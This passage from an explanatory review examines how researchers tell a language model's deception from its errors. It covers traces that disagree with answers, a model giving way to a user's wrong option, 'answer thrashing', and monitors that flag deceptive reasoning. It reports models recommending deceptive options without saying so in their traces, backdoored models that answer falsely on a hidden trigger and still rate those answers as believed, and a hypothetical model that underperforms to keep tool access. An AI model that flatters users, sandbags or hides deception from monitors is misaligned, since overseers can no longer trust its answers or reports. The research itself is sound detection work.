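There is also some doubt about what the traces concluded. The judge saw at most 6,000 characters of each, so it would have missed a late change of conclusion if the end of a long trace was cut off. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label 100 of the mismatches independently. It agreed on 86, declined to name a conclusion on 13 and disagreed on one. But GPT-4o read the same shortened text, so it couldn't have caught this error either. The 13 abstentions suggest that some traces were ambiguous, and Li and colleagues describe the pattern as a partial decoupling, not a clean case where the "model knows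 and lies".

A measurement at the moment of answering gives stronger support. The researchers measured the probability of each option just before Qwen3-32B wrote its answer letter. In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. So the model seems to have favoured the right answer up to the last step. None of the four tests of abandoned answers can establish this.

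It's odd, then, that the model wrote something else, since a model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.82 should write it about four times in five. Li and colleagues think the wrong letter suggested by the user pulls the reply away, and the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had named one. But many of the mismatches could also be the one in five expected by chance. Sampling only the reply, say 20 times, with the whole trace fixed would distinguish the two explanations. If about 16 of the 20 replies gave the correct letter, the original was an unlucky draw. If nearly all gave the user's letter, something about the pressure was overriding the conclusion of the reasoning.

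When the trace and the reply disagree, the trace is also not necessarily the model's true opinion. Li and colleagues tried to repair mismatches by regenerating the reply to agree with the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of these regenerations spoiled an answer that would otherwise have been right, and 13% corrected an error. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 35% and 19%. This suggests that in many mismatches the reply was correct and the trace was not. They attribute the harm to the fact that, after repeated challenges, a trace contains the user's wrong option as well as the correct one.

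### Correct steps and a wrong last line

The same mismatch can occur without pressure. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models chains of logical operations that each take two true-or-false values and return a third. Some operations were familiar, such as AND and OR. Others had invented names, such as BLIF, which is true only when the first value is true and the second is false. The prompt always included the operation's full table of results, so the model only had to apply it repeatedly.

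On 450 chains of seven operations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors. In all 31, every written step was correct but the stated answer was wrong. The researchers then generated 300 new chains and used a program to check the model's 34 errors. In every one, the last step gave "True" and the answer was "False".

A chance baseline is useless here because there are only two possible answers, so a coin toss gets the right value half the time. The derivation check settles whether the correct answer was chance, since seven correct steps lead to the correct value. By the justification standard, the model knew the answer on all 31 problems. It could also find the answer in its own working. When the researchers showed Claude each of the 31 chains in a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced, it gave the right value every time, and GPT-4o did so for 30.

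Yet these answers don't seem dishonest. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its working in the reply, where any reader could see "True" on one line and "False" on the next, and it had no apparent reason to prefer the wrong value. When instructed to look up and state the relevant row of the table at each step, it made no errors on the 300 chains. That instruction could prevent slips in reading off the result, but it presumably would not have removed a motive to mislead.

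Rao and colleagues call the fault structural because its rate barely changed with sampling randomness (57, 53 and 51 mismatches in 900 attempts at each of three settings). The errors also recur on particular problems. When the researchers reran the 31 failed problems at the least random setting, 46% of the attempts repeated the mismatch, compared with about 6% over all problems. But more than half of the reruns did not repeat it, so "structural" is too strong for any single error.

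The fault is also narrow. The same model made far fewer errors on chains of eight operations, and GPT-4o made none on chains of seven. The result shows that a model can write a complete and correct derivation and then give a wrong answer without any incentive to deceive, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of deception.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic describes a stranger mismatch in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which reports the results of tests done before the model's release. While training on a geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48. It commented on this as it worked, at one point writing "I keep writing 48 by accident". Its reply ended with a line of algebra that gave 24, followed by a boxed final answer of 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

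The model wrote 48 in this case because the answer key in its training data wrongly had 48, so training had rewarded it for that answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 back through the model's internal activations to a feature that promotes writing "48", which was already active while the model was reading the question, before it had calculated anything. The model remembered the wrong answer and calculated the right one, the reverse of the earlier example, in which a model half-remembers 204 and then miscalculates 212.

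In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic defines thrashing as cases where "the model intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one", notices the mistake and fails again. It found thrashing on variable names in code as well as on answers, and now attributes it more broadly to memorised sequences. It estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the correct output, but occasionally gives up and returns something empty. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in the pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect thrashing to be common in real use of either model.

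Thrashing makes it hard to say what a model believes, because the model has two sources for an answer. If the model were asked a neutral question about the triangle three times, as in Ren and colleagues' procedure, it might box 48 each time even though its own calculation gave 24. The procedure would treat 48 as the model's belief, so the answer would count as inaccurate but honest. If the calculation were treated as the belief, the same answer would count as dishonest. Consistent answers are reasonable evidence of belief for most facts, but they can also come from a memorised string that the model's reasoning contradicts.

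Partway through the transcript, the model also writes that it is going to give 48 in its response because its fingers are evidently possessed. Read literally, this is a plan to give an answer it has just calculated to be wrong. But the joke about possession presents the 48 as a failure of control, and there is no sign that the model was trying to make anyone believe 48 was correct. It also left the algebra that gives 24 in its reply, directly above the box.

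### What evidence of intent would look like

Asad and colleagues used a monitor (GPT-5 Nano) to classify responses as deceptive or not, based on the question, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the correct answer. Under their rubric, a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer counts as deceptive only if it is consequential and there is evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. The rubric excludes ordinary errors, cases without enough evidence, and deceptive plans that the model considers in its trace but rejects. The monitor's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916 (1 is perfect, and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score).

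Under this rubric, the BALL trace is an ordinary error. It contains no contradiction, because the model rejects 12 in its reasoning and answers accordingly. The chains of seven operations contain a contradiction but show no sign of purpose. The replies that gave way to the user are the hardest to classify, since the model had a possible motive in pleasing the user and, by the measurement just before the answer letter, still favoured the correct option. But nothing indicates that it wanted the user to believe the wrong one, so the rubric would not flag these replies, for lack of evidence.

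However, looking only for written plans to mislead would miss some deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant a loss, such as missing out on a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work the manager was praising. The models had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers then cut traces from Gemma 3 27B before they revealed the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the decision. Gemini identified about 97% of the traces that led to an honest recommendation, but only about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one.

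The traces are more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Their sample was half honest and half deceptive. If Gemini labelled 53% of the deceptive traces and only 3% of the honest ones as deceptive, about 95% of its predictions of deception were right. But nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that showed no sign of deception, so a trace without a stated plan to deceive is weak evidence of honesty.

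Resampling doesn't solve the problem either. Yuan and colleagues drew five traces for each dilemma and found that deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Deceptive recommendations also changed more easily when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added noise to the model's activations. If lies about facts behave the same way, a model that hid the answer 12 on one attempt would usually give 12 on the next, just as it would if the first answer had been a mistake. But recommending that someone else keep quiet about a colleague's work differs from misstating an answer, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of whether the models had any intent.

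More convincing evidence would come from changing the motive and keeping the question the same. Suppose a researcher asks the BALL question in a neutral form, and again with a notice that models which do well on counting problems will lose access to some tool. If the model answers 12 in 95% of neutral attempts and 20% of the others, the notice is affecting the answer. The researcher would then check three things in the wrong attempts:

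- whether the trace still contains a sound argument for 12 and no objection to it;
- whether the model favours 12 immediately before it replies;
- whether an equally long notice with no bearing on the score leaves the accuracy unchanged, which would rule out simple distraction.

A model that passed all three tests would be giving a wrong answer it did not believe, for a reason the researcher had supplied. The tests go beyond Ren and colleagues' design because they examine the trace as well as compare statements.

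The existing counts of abandoned correct answers come from MATH-500, AIME and GPQA questions, which give a model no obvious reason to prefer a wrong answer. The counts alone therefore can't support a claim that the model lied, even when it clearly favoured the correct answer at some point. A motive could still come from training, as the faulty answer key for the triangle shows, but the researcher would have to find it there.

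Asking the model about its answer afterwards is an easier check. Asad and colleagues showed finished answers to the same model in a new conversation, without the instructions that had produced them, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The model still reported low belief in the deceptive answers. Across their tests, these ratings distinguished deceptive responses from others with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it had not.

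When a model abandons 12 and answers 18, low belief in 18 isn't enough to show deception, because a model that had been guessing should also report low belief in 18. The researcher would need to ask about 12 as well. A model that guessed should rate both numbers low, one that sincerely changed its mind should rate 18 above 12, and one that withheld 12 should rate it well above 18. A model that slipped would give the same ratings as one that withheld 12, so this check narrows the explanations, but the researcher would still need to test for motive.

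The check can also fail altogether. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their belief in their false answers as high, so a researcher relying on the ratings would have taken the answers for honest mistakes.
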